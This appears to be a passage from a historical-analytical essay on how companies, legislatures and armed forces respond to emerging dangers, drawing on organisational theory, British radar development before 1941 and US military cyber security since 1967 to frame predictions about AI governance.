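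Nokia's managers faced both kinds of trouble between 2005 and 2010. At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of all smartphones sold, and Apple's new iPhone had 5 percent of the market. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, found that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their superiors and peers. The top managers pressed for results without revealing how serious the outside threat was. The middle managers held back bad news, so their superiors thought the company's software was better than it was. Contrary to the reversed prediction, an internal fault did not produce open dissent, perhaps because the people who could see it feared their bosses.

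Support for threat rigidity is thinner than its popularity suggests. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier research, much of it from the 1940s and 1950s. Vuori and Huy point out that later tests often used stand-ins for threat, such as a firm's return on assets, rather than what groups inside the firm perceived. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of this work and concluded that scholars still need to establish which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Some tests have supported the theory, at least in part. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that threats had the predicted effects but opportunities did not. *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (Marcus, 1988) found that, after the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear power operators with poor records responded to the regulator's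 proposals with rule-bound behaviour, which perpetuated their poor performance.

Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, object that scholars treat rigidity as inevitable. Organisations that reliably became more open under outside threat would be evidence against the theory, and training may produce such organisations. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) argues that organisations can respond less rigidly if they adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents, or use crew resource management, the aviation training that teaches junior crew to challenge a captain. Armed forces have plenty of experience with both. If these habits carry over from aviation to software, an air force might handle bad news about its AI better than a company would.

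Clark Gilbert (2005) studied newspapers facing the internet and distinguished two failures that the theory of threat rigidity treats as one, failing to change where money goes and failing to change how people work. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest from the European business school ESCP, he found that seeing a threat was necessary and sufficient to release money, but that it made routines more rigid. Newspapers that feared the internet paid for websites, then ran them much like the printed paper. In *Change in the presence of residual fit* (2006), Gilbert followed a single newspaper and found that a separate unit could treat the internet as an opportunity while the parent company treated it as a threat.

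For AI, this suggests that a company that feels threatened will hire safety researchers and buy them computing power but leave its release schedule and promotion rules as they were. Safety funding would then be a poor sign that costly action, such as delaying a release, was coming. Gilbert's remedy of setting up a separate team would also work poorly for AI safety. A newspaper's web team can build a new product without the newsroom's help, but a safety team can't make the main product safer unless the people who build and launch it change what they do.

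König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated the study with booksellers and telecom companies and found "important anomalies". Fear of loss led managers to commit money only when they felt a medium degree of control over the outcome. The prospect of gain could also lead them to commit money, if they felt in control. If the same is true of hazards, executives will underspend on safety when they believe that AI's course is beyond their control, and also when they are sure they can fix any problem later. Applying these findings to AI safety is a large extrapolation, but it can be checked because executives could state either belief in public.

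### Why legislatures move late and then suddenly

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked why the US Congress seemed to neglect supervising government agencies. They distinguished two methods of supervision. In a "police patrol", a committee inspects a sample of an agency's activities for faults. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and organised groups ways to watch agencies and complain, and responds when they do. On patrol, legislators spend time on activities that turn out to be harmless. An alarm requires little effort from them and brings them a voter who will be grateful for help, so McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress rationally prefers alarms.

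An alarm requires someone who knows about the harm, cares enough to complain and can reach a legislator. Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that those who sound alarms are by definition groups affected by an agency's decisions. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to complain, and the people who know most about a dangerous AI system usually work for the company that would bear the cost of any restriction. Generals and arms makers, by contrast, know about foreign weapons and stand to gain from larger budgets. Legislatures should therefore recognise threats from adversaries sooner than hazards from their own country's industry.

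There is a fair amount of evidence that Congress looks for problems without waiting for complaints. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that it oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring, though they also describe committees responding to alarms. Congress evidently does some patrolling, but it may not patrol the areas where new dangers arise. If a standing committee found a serious AI hazard through routine inspection, before any outsider complained, that would clearly contradict the fire-alarm prediction.

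Individual legislators can act much earlier than the chamber. Hall and Miler (2008) studied why legislators intervene in agency decisions and found that interest groups raise alarms and help sympathetic members respond. Napolio and Rezaee (2023), in *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings*, argue that members at the ideological extremes have the most incentive to do oversight, including serious oversight. If so, some of the first warnings will come from members whose colleagues are used to ignoring them. Other members may want more scrutiny in general but leave the work to someone else.

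John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how an issue gets from these few members to the whole chamber. Kingdon interviewed officials and others involved in US health and transport policy, and described three largely independent "streams". In one, people recognise problems; in another, specialists work on proposals; in the third, politics changes with elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens briefly when a crisis or an election gives advocates a chance to join the three. A bill on AI may therefore wait in committee for years and then pass within weeks, even though its text is no better than before.

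Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), describe long periods of stability broken by bursts of change. In the 1950s a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controlled American policy on nuclear power, which most people saw as progress. Critics later took their doubts about safety to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Each new forum brought more attention, which drew in more critics, until the circle lost control of the issue. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Attention can therefore shift without a great disaster, but only if there are committed critics and another forum where they can raise the issue.

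In later work on US federal budgets, Jones and Baumgartner found many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would produce. They attributed this partly to friction, the rules and habits that make any decision hard. If warnings add one unit of pressure a year and friction blocks any change smaller than twenty units, an institution will do nothing for nineteen years and then change by twenty units at once. Without friction, it would change by one unit every year.

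Together, these theories predict how a legislature will respond to AI. A few members and outside groups notice the danger and draft bills, but most legislators hear no complaints from their own voters, and party leaders have more urgent business. Then an accident or an attack hurts or frightens many people, and voters everywhere complain at once. Party leaders need something to vote on, so they take up an existing bill. The chamber passes it quickly, and attention shifts to other issues.

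Congress began its first investigation after the defeat at the Wabash in 1791, in which 650 American soldiers died. Cohen (2026), in *Investigating the investigators*, traces modern oversight to that defeat. But a disaster does not guarantee that legislators will make every necessary change. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 called stronger congressional oversight one of its most difficult and important recommendations. Simon (2013) reports that reform had stalled four years later, because the public demanded changes to the executive branch and took much less interest in Congress.

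Kingdon's theory is the hardest of these to refute, because a historian can nearly always find a crisis or an election shortly before a law. A fair test requires defining in advance what counts as a policy window. Steady, moderate tightening of the law over many years would count against Baumgartner and Jones's theory. All of this work relies heavily on evidence from the United States. A parliamentary government with a firm majority faces fewer obstacles, so its delays should be shorter and its jumps in policy smaller.

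### Predictable surprises in all three institutions

Bazerman and Watkins's work on predictable surprises applies to armed forces as much as to companies and legislatures. They identify three sources of failure. People discount the future and trust too much in luck, organisations scatter what they know among departments, and groups that gain from inaction lobby to preserve it. In one of their cases, American aviation security before September 2001, officials had known about the weaknesses for years and airlines had resisted paying to fix them.

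The theory gives no reason to expect armed forces to be the quickest. If they repeatedly acted on such problems long before companies and legislatures with the same information, the theory would be missing something important. The evidence against it would be stronger if inquiries after disasters usually found that leaders had received no warning, or if leaders who had been warned usually paid for prevention in time. Inquiries are an imperfect test because, like histories of asbestos, they are written with hindsight. The records of oil companies that studied climate change are a better test, because their scientists made forecasts with dates on them.

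### Predictions for AI

The predictions below extend the theories to AI. A company takes "costly action" when it gives up substantial revenue or lets a rival get ahead, so a delay of a few weeks that loses no customers does not qualify. A "shock" is an event that kills people, does large-scale damage or dominates the news for weeks.

| Institution | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
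|---|---|---|
| Companies | Staff describe hazards in their own AI before officers or legislators do | Officers or legislators repeatedly describe these hazards first |
| Companies | Spending on safety rises well before any costly action | Companies that expand safety teams delay or limit profitable products at about the same time |
| Companies | Costly action follows law, liability, customer demand or a shock | A company takes costly action without any of these while its rivals carry on |
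| Legislatures | Individual members raise the danger years before their chamber passes a binding law | A chamber legislates within months of the first member's warning, or members stay silent until party leaders act |
| Legislatures | Binding limits come after a shock or a rapid spread of public concern, in one large step | A chamber passes strict limits while the public is paying little attention, or tightens them gradually over many years |
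| Legislatures | Money and laws to meet a foreign rival's AI come before binding limits on the country's own AI industry | Binding limits on domestic AI companies come first |

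## Radar and the bomber threat, 1932 to 1941

Posen and Rosen disagree most directly about British air defence between the world wars. Posen credits it to ministers, while Rosen credits senior officers who had supported it since 1923. Radar, which detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, was developed midway through this period. Germany and the United States developed it at about the same time as Britain, so the case also shows how three countries used much the same device.

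### From Baldwin's warning to Chain Home

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that nothing could protect the man in the street from bombing, because "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin was then Lord President of the Council, a senior minister but not Prime Minister. According to Hansard, he argued that the defenders of a city would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster. He was arguing for disarmament and did not ask for better fighters.

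The Royal Air Force (RAF) had some evidence against Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through. Alexander, in *'Despised and Neglected'?*, reports that only nine of 57 daytime raids evaded the defences in the 1928 exercises, and that in 1931 fighters intercepted 83 percent of daytime raids and 46 percent of night raids on London. But *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history, agrees with Baldwin because bombers were getting faster, so fighters now had to be ordered to take off while the enemy was still well out to sea. Cortes (2026), in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, reports that fighters intercepted only two in five attackers in the 1934 exercise.

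That November, a government committee estimated that fighters needed 16 minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour, which would cover about 67 miles in that time. The RAF had been trying to hear engines with concrete "acoustic mirrors" up to 200 feet long, but these could not reliably detect aircraft at anywhere near that range.

A. P. Rowe, an assistant to Harry Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, looked through the ministry's files on early warning and found only 53. He told Wimperis in a memorandum that Britain would probably lose any war that began within ten years unless scientists found a new way to help air defence. Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* dates this to June 1934, whereas Alexander places the file search after a visit to an acoustic mirror in October. By about November, Wimperis had proposed a scientific committee. The Tizard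 Committee, chaired by Henry Tizard, a chemist who had flown in the First World War, first met on 28 January 1935.

Wimperis had asked Robert Watson-Watt, head of a government radio laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable a pilot. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that no existing transmitter was powerful enough, but suggested that an aircraft might reflect a detectable echo. He remembered a 1932 report by Post Office engineers who had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their signals. The report had circulated without attracting attention because people concerned with telephone links had no reason to look for bombers, which is consistent with Ocasio's work on attention.

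Hugh Dowding, the air marshal responsible for research, wanted proof before releasing money. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry, while Watson-Watt's team watched a receiver about six miles away. One run was disappointing, but the other three gave clear echoes at up to eight miles. Cortes dates this test to 1934, but the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the receiver, *Radar apparatus for the detection of radio echoes from aircraft*, confirms that it took place in 1935.

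The ministry then acted quickly. It released £10,000, and the team was at Orford Ness on the Suffolk coast by 13 May, according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*. By September the equipment could track aircraft well enough for Watson-Watt to propose a chain of coastal stations, and in December the government approved £60,000 for the first five.

Building the stations was harder. DeGering's *Radar Contact* describes the first air exercise, in September 1936, as a disaster, with only one transmitter tower standing. In the summer of 1937 only one station worked satisfactorily, but the Air Ministry, with Treasury approval, ordered the rest of the chain without waiting for the first five. The network, Chain Home, began a constant watch at Easter 1939. Cortes counts 20 stations in operation by that September, while DeGering counts 29. The whole chain cost about £10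 million.

### What Parliament's alarm achieved

Winston Churchill, then a Conservative MP without a government post, and Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had been pressing for this sort of research since 1934. Lindemann wrote to *The Times* that summer, and in the autumn they went to the French resort of Aix-les-Bains to lobby Baldwin. They believed the Air Ministry had given up on the problem and wanted powerful politicians to supervise the work through the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main forum for military planning.

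In March 1935 the Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, announced a new subcommittee on air defence. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that it had met only twice by June, when Churchill complained in the Commons of "a slow-motion picture". MacDonald replied that the Tizard Committee was working every day and that he was optimistic, but secrecy prevented him from explaining why. Parliament had learned of the Tizard Committee's existence on 27 February, the day after the Daventry test, according to British Official Wireless' *Danger from the Air*, but nobody told members about radar.

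Churchill's pressure did not start the radar programme, because the Tizard Committee had already met when he saw MacDonald in February. The political subcommittee later backed the construction of Chain Home, so the lobbying probably made the money easier to get.

Churchill's intervention also nearly did harm. He secured Lindemann a place on the Tizard Committee, where Lindemann demanded more resources for infrared detection and for mines dropped in the path of bombers. The other members thought neither would be ready in time. Several resigned in protest in 1936, and the ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann. Two years later, with Chain Home under construction, Churchill (1938) was still complaining of a "slow-motion picture" in *Churchill’s frustration with the Air Defence Research Committee*. He was right about the urgency, but his adviser's preferred remedies would have taken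 people and money from radar, which worked.

### The plotting rooms

Radar operators were trained to estimate a raid's distance, direction, height and size from a small movement in a line of light. Reports from two stations often placed the same raid in slightly different positions, so staff in a "filter room" compared them and settled on a single track. They passed it to the operations rooms of Fighter Command and its groups and sectors, where plotters moved markers across a large map. Chain Home covered only the seaward side, so the Observer Corps tracked raids from the ground once they had crossed the coast. A group controller chose which squadrons to send, and a sector controller guided the pilots by radio.

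The RAF began practising this at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, in 1936, before it had any operational radar stations. Tizard gave the controllers a rule based on an isosceles triangle. They drew a line between the fighters and the bombers, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle from the other end. At equal speeds both would reach the tip of the triangle together, and a faster fighter would get there first. When the bombers changed course, the calculations took too long. During one trial the station commander, Eustace Grenfell, corrected a mistake by eye and the pilot made the interception. Tizard then concluded that an experienced controller could often do without the calculation.

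The speed of reporting mattered as much as geometry. According to a report on the August 1937 exercise, quoted by DeGering, a sector needed one plot per minute for each raid, so four a minute to handle four raids at once. Someone relaying reports from five stations by telephone had to pass them on at five times the rate of a single station, and even a perfect radar set would have been of little use if they could not keep up.

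Early warning let RAF fighters wait on the ground until controllers knew where to send them. Otherwise the RAF would have had to keep fighters on patrol whenever danger threatened, which would have worn out the squadrons. In 1940 roughly 600 Hurricanes and Spitfires faced more than 1,400 German bombers and nearly 1,000 fighters, so the RAF had little capacity for wasted flights. Radar gave the controllers time, but most of the arrangements for using that time were older than radar. Churchill later described the British achievement as "operational efficiency rather than novelty of equipment", as Alexander notes.

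Chain Home could miss low-flying aircraft, and it was not accurate enough to guide a pilot to within sight of a bomber at night. Both weaknesses mattered when Germany turned to night bombing.

### Did civilians force air defence on the Royal Air Force?

Posen's best evidence is about the RAF's leaders. In 1934 the Chief of the Air Staff, Edward Ellington, refused to add fighters if that meant fewer bombers, because he believed the 17 fighter squadrons already planned were enough. The Chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, then rewrote the rearmament programme, cutting the proposed sums for the army and navy and nearly doubling the RAF's. In late 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, put fighters ahead of heavy bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* dates the real start of innovation to the priority given to Fighter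 Command. Posen also treats Dowding, who led that command from 1936, as an outsider who worked against the RAF's preference for bombing.

The evidence for Rosen's argument goes back to 1917. After German aircraft killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London that year, Major General Edward Ashmore took charge of all the city's guns, searchlights and fighters, and connected them to ground observers by telephone. RAF and army planners revived the scheme in 1923. They planned for fighters to meet bombers 35 miles inland, the distance the bombers would cover while the fighters climbed to 14,000 feet. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF and a strong believer in bombing, wanted only 13 of the 52 squadrons to be fighters. Four senior officers argued for between 14 and 20, and Trenchard accepted 17.

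Alexander concludes that from 1925 Britain had the only integrated air defence system in the world, and that radar improved a system the RAF already had. *Invented and Predicted Futures*, a paper from King's College London, likewise attributes the success of 1940 to long development rather than to Dowding alone. Tizard had discussed "electrical" methods of detection with the commander of the air defences, Robert Brooke-Popham, in October 1934, three months before his committee first met. This is evidence against Rowe's impression that airmen and scientists had not been working together at all.

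Alexander was an RAF officer defending the RAF in its own journal, so his verdict is likely to be generous. But the aircraft numbers in the official history support him for the years 1934 to 1936. Fighters made up 34 percent of the bombers and fighters planned for home defence in the 1923 scheme. Their share rose to 40 percent in the government's first expansion scheme, in July 1934, then fell to 33 percent in 1935 and 29 percent in February 1936. Ministers were buying more aircraft of every kind, mainly to deter Germany, and made no lasting shift towards fighters until Inskip's review. In 1935 they also approved only part of a new plan for guns and searchlights that the Air Ministry wanted in full.

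Civilians decided that there should be a home air force. The War Cabinet ordered the unified command of 1917, and the Cabinet approved the 52 squadrons in 1923 although it assumed there would be no great war for ten years. Rosen's account is stronger on how the system came to work, and Posen's on how large it became. The scientists fit neither account neatly, since they were civilians but no minister had sent them to reform the RAF. Cortes thinks their involvement in tactics was decisive. It was important at Biggin Hill, though Lindemann had been advising on anti-aircraft defence as early as 1928.

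### Germany and the United States

In Germany, the navy was the first to take a serious interest in radar. Rudolf Kühnhold, a physicist at its signals research establishment, wanted to find ships by radio, as sonar finds submarines by sound. GEMA, a small firm founded in 1934, built the equipment and in 1935 showed the navy's commander, Erich Raeder, that it could detect a ship. GEMA later made Seetakt, a set for warships, and Freya, which gave warning of aircraft and could turn to follow them, unlike the fixed masts of Chain Home.

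The Luftwaffe, the German air force, had less use for early warning because it expected to attack. Its bombers were meant mainly to support the army, and when the war began it had only a handful of Freya radar sets. German radar could be effective, as in December 1939, when sets on the coast detected 22 British bombers heading for Wilhelmshaven and the defenders shot down 12. But Germany had no national network like the British one. The fighter commander Adolf Galland later called British radar and fighter control a bitter surprise and said, "We had nothing of the kind" (quoted in DeGering).

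In May 1939 the Luftwaffe sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin*, carrying radio receivers, along the English coast to find out what the tall masts there were for. The crew heard only loud static and learned nothing about the masts, while British radar operators tracked the airship and saw that its navigator had misjudged its position by nine miles. Germany's own radar sets used much shorter wavelengths, which may have led the crew to listen for the wrong kind of signal.

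American researchers noticed the effect before British researchers did. In June 1930 Lawrence Hyland, of the Naval Research Laboratory, was testing a direction finder when passing aircraft disturbed the signal. By 1932 the laboratory could detect aircraft up to 50 miles away but could not fix their positions, and the work had little money or official support. Robert Page began developing pulsed radar there in 1934 and detected an aircraft with it in April 1936, almost a year after Watson-Watt's team had its first pulsed equipment working. Geography explains the difference in pace better than talent does, since no hostile air force could reach Washington.

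American officers also understood the need for a warning network. In an exercise at Fort Bragg in 1938, about 1,800 people at more than 300 observation posts reported every "enemy" aircraft that passed over them. By 1940 the army had its own long-range radar, the mobile SCR-270, but it still had no radar network or trained controllers.

On 7 December 1941 Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating one of these sets at Opana, on the north coast of the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but they kept the set on, and two minutes later they saw an unusually large echo more than 130 miles to the north. Elliott telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had just left. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot with almost no training for the job. He knew that American bombers were due from California, assumed the echo came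 from them and told the operators not to worry. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor just before eight.

The call had come more than half an hour before the attack, about twice the warning that British planners had wanted in 1934. Tyler's guess was reasonable, since he had no way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In March 1941 Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger had named a surprise air attack from carriers as the most likely and dangerous threat to Oahu. The armed forces had recognised the threat and bought the radar, but had not staffed the room where radar reports were supposed to be turned into orders.

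### Scoring the three institutions

Britain has the fullest record of the four steps. Ministers are hard to classify because they sat in Parliament but controlled the armed forces, so the table credits members of Parliament only with what they did as legislators.

| Step | RAF and Air Ministry | British companies | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | By 1917, under attack | No known early warning | Churchill and a few others pressed for research from 1934 |
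| Stating | Joint air defence plans from 1923 | None needed to win the contracts | Left mostly to ministers |
| Resourcing | Fighters and observers in the 1920s; radar from 1935 | Built equipment to government order from 1937 | Approved money for air expansion from 1934 |
| Acting at a cost | Partly: the Air Staff still favoured bombers until ministers overruled it in 1937 | Hardly tested, since the work paid | Followed the Cabinet's lead |

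The armed forces were ahead in all three countries, though in Germany this was more true of the navy than of the air force. Companies mostly waited for a customer. Metropolitan-Vickers and Cossor made transmitters and receivers for Chain Home once the Air Ministry ordered them, and GEMA depended on the German navy. In the United States, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories reported in 1933 that they had detected aircraft by radio, but this was a by-product of other experiments. Westinghouse joined the army's radar work under a contract in 1938.

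Legislators had little influence on radar outside Britain. The German Reichstag had no independent power after 1933. Several American senators and representatives watched an army radar test in May 1937, when the equipment found 13 of 15 aircraft at night, but the offer of another $200,000 for research then came from the Secretary of War. In Britain too, secrecy weakened Parliament's oversight. When a member later asked Baldwin, by then Prime Minister, whether he still thought the bomber would get through, Hansard records only a reference to "valuable progress" and a refusal to give details.

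The armed forces' score owes something to luck, and judging British planners by 1940 alone would overstate their foresight. The British built their air defences in 1923 against France, which had 600 aircraft but never attacked, and turned them to face Germany eleven years later. The false alarm preserved skills that Britain later needed. The British then feared a "knock-out blow" against London at the start of a war, although the official history found that this fear rested more on speculation than on evidence of German plans.

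Bombers were already known to be dangerous, since London had been bombed within living memory. The threat came from a rival's aircraft, and radar would give airmen more equipment and more to do, so an officer could argue for it without asking the RAF to give up a weapon because its own technology was hazardous. The nearest test of how the RAF would respond to such a request concerns its own bombers, though these were inadequate rather than dangerous to the RAF. Under the 1935 scheme, three-sevenths of the planned bomber force could not reach a worthwhile target in Germany from British airfields. The Air Staff knew this and still regarded bombers as the country's main protection.

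## Cyber attack, from the 1960s to the present

The US Department of Defense set up its first joint unit for defending computer networks 31 years after its first clear warning about them, whereas Britain had a working chain of radar stations four years after the Daventry test. Network security, unlike radar, required officers to distrust equipment they had already bought. A cyber attack is both an adversary threat and an own-technology hazard, because the attacker gets in through faults in the victim's own machines and habits.

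### A warning in 1967 and a film in 1983

*Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) described how outsiders could steal files from a computer that many people shared through remote terminals, and raised the possibility that a foreign intelligence service would try. Willis Ware ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. He gave the paper in April 1967, shortly before the Defense Department launched the ARPANET, the network of research computers that grew into the internet.

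In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, Kaplan describes how the paper reached Lawrence Roberts, the ARPANET's chief scientist, who begged his superior not to impose a security requirement. Roberts said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles, and that the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. He was right about the Russians, who took about three decades. By then, networks without built-in security had spread across much of the world. Although Roberts's low estimate of the immediate danger was a fair reason to postpone some precautions, it was a poor basis for a design that others would copy for thirty years.

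Roberts also sat on the government task force that Ware chaired from late 1967. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which people with security clearances used guarded terminals, but not an open one with uncleared users and unprotected lines. The Defense Department classified the report because readers might take it for official policy, although all the information in it was available in a good technical library. RAND did not reissue it for the public until 1979.

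The department's rules were stricter in 1970 than the task force wanted. Security directives prohibited shared systems of this kind, and the department's own experts on the task force most urgently recommended relaxing the directives so that contractors and military centres could gain experience. The department had therefore given up these systems for the sake of security before it understood the problem well. The task force also asked for interim standards and for an agency to certify systems as secure, which it expected to be hard to create quickly.

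In Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), an Air Force panel urged a development programme "without delay". Ware's *Security and Privacy in the 80s* (1980) described progress after 1967 as very slow except at a few defence installations. Around the same time, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, set up a Computer Security Center to test the Defense Department's hardware and software.

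On 4 June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. The answer came quickly because a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA already knew about the problem. The film's writers had learned from Willis Ware, who had warned the Defense Department 16 years earlier, that officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends.

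Reagan signed a confidential directive on computer security on 17 September 1984. It put the NSA in charge of securing both civilian and military systems. Congress objected, and the subject dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years. When intrusions revived it under President Clinton, Kaplan writes, senior officials had forgotten the directive or had never known of it. An institution can therefore identify a threat and later forget that it did, which complicates any scale that assumes recognition only increases.

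### How Congress came to legislate

Congress's interest in computer crime began with fraud. *Computer Crime* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, dates that interest to the Congress of 1975–76, when federal auditors identified 69 computer-related crimes against government programmes, with losses of more than $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a computer crime bill in 1977, but it failed in two successive Congresses, partly because members thought it extended federal power too far.

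Ware opposed a version of the bill too. He did not doubt that computers were vulnerable, but argued that nobody had worked out how using a computer makes a crime different. A broad law might expose an employee to a felony charge for printing a calendar on the office machine. He thought the evidence supported better security controls but not yet new legislation. Some of the delay in Congress therefore came from a defensible dispute over the remedy, and does not show that members had missed the danger.

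Reports of teenage hackers broke the deadlock. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, records several days of hearings in 1983 on young computer enthusiasts such as the Milwaukee 414s. Congress passed its first computer crime act in October 1984, in the final hours of the session. The act made it a felony to obtain classified information from a computer without authority, and a misdemeanour to break into federal or bank records. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act widened these offences in 1986.

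The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* credits *WarGames* and White House pressure for these laws. Both may have helped, but Ribicoff's bill was already six years old when the film opened. In Kingdon's terms, publicity had opened a policy window for an existing proposal. The publicity was also misleading. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the press had exaggerated the threat from teenage hackers, and that dishonest employees with authorised access were a far greater risk.

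Some members of Congress took a broader view. *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (April 1984), from the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials, listed electric power, telephones, banking and air traffic control among the systems at risk. It found managers reluctant to pay for safeguards that might slow their systems down, and proposed a national commission and an "early warning" system for the public. The crime laws set penalties for intruders but did not require the companies that built or ran the machines to improve security.

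The Computer Security Act of 1987 grew out of the quarrel over Reagan's directive. Representative Jack Brooks and his allies did not want a foreign surveillance agency to supervise Americans' computers, so Congress made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for setting standards for unclassified civilian government systems. They had good reason to worry about privacy, but the decision took authority away from the agency that knew most about breaking into computers. Congress later imposed binding duties on private industry one sector at a time, including banks in 1999 and the power grid in 2005, two years after a huge blackout. A broader bill failed in the Senate in 2012.

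### Why an exercise persuaded people when reports had not

Warnings multiplied in the mid-1990s. Warner recounts in *US Cyber Command's First Decade* that the Defense Department's science advisers wrote in 1996 of a "tunnel of vulnerability". Congressional auditors raised similar concerns that year, but few senior officers took much notice. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, the NSA's director, spent a year getting permission to attack the department's real networks in the Joint Staff's annual exercise, Eligible Receiver.

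On 9 June 1997, a 25-member NSA red team began a simulated attack on the US military's computer networks. Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, reports that the team could use only commercially available equipment and software. It had been given two weeks but finished in four days. On the first day it entered the command centre that would transmit a president's orders in wartime. Many computers had no password, and others used "password" or "12345". When the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate proved harder to enter, a team member telephoned, pretended to be from the IT department and was given the password. The team altered messages and deleted files until one officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control." Only one person in the Defense Department, a technical officer with the Marines in the Pacific, responded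 effectively, by taking his server offline.

John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense that July, had earlier told Minihan that a briefing on information warfare was giving him a headache. After the exercise he saw photographs of discarded password lists and heard recordings of officers reading their passwords to strangers. He then asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody was.

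The exercise gave Hamre proof of what 25 people had done to his own department, whereas the reports had only described what an attacker might do to a kind of system. The 25 were banned from using secret tools, so nobody could claim that only the NSA could have done it. Hamre could follow a recorded telephone call without understanding the software. Dowding had wanted the same kind of proof before he paid for radar. Hamre was also new to the post, so he could order changes without defending his own earlier decisions.

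Some of the people who tell this story had a stake in it. Minihan wanted a larger budget, and Brigadier General John Campbell, who presented the results, later commanded the unit created because of them. Martelle reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) that Campbell and two leaders of the red team have campaigned to make the records public. The department has declassified some of the documents, so the outline of the story does not depend only on their memories.

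An exercise also could not show that a real enemy would attack. In February 1998, as 2,000 Marines deployed to the Gulf during a crisis with Iraq, intruders broke into at least 11 of the US Defense Department's systems. They came partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways to Iraq, and officials wondered whether Iraq was responsible. According to the National Security Archive (2023), investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, took three weeks to find two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel who was guiding them. Iraq was not responsible, but the weakness in the department's software was real. Later in 1998 administrators noticed Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions that took large amounts of sensitive but unclassified material. Investigators traced the intrusions to Russia.

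### Why the defences stayed weak

The department set up Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense in December 1998, after Hamre had found that nobody was in charge. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) describes the negotiations, in which the services argued about how much authority the task force should have. The Navy resisted a rule that would automatically give the task force authority over a unit's systems once an alert reached a certain level. This was a reasonable objection, since a commander could lose control of a network during a fight. The Navy also objected that the draft charter gave the top two posts to the Air Force.

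A deputy secretary can create an office in months, but he has to rely on others to repair thousands of computers. The red team had needed only a few careless offices, so the department had to make every office careful. The department was also becoming more exposed. Warner explains that it moved routine business onto commercial networks, which foreigners also used, because this reduced its need for expensive systems of its own. Officials' slides from 1999 still listed unresolved legal questions, inadequate detection of intruders and the lack of an effective warning system. Like the newspapers Gilbert studied, the department had funded a response but largely kept its old routines.

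Over the next twelve years the department reorganised the task force four times. In 2008 a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious software to classified and unclassified networks. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. In November 2008, 41 years after Ware's paper, the department banned flash drives. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used them to carry data where connections were poor, so this was a clear case of the department acting on a threat even though doing so made its own work harder.

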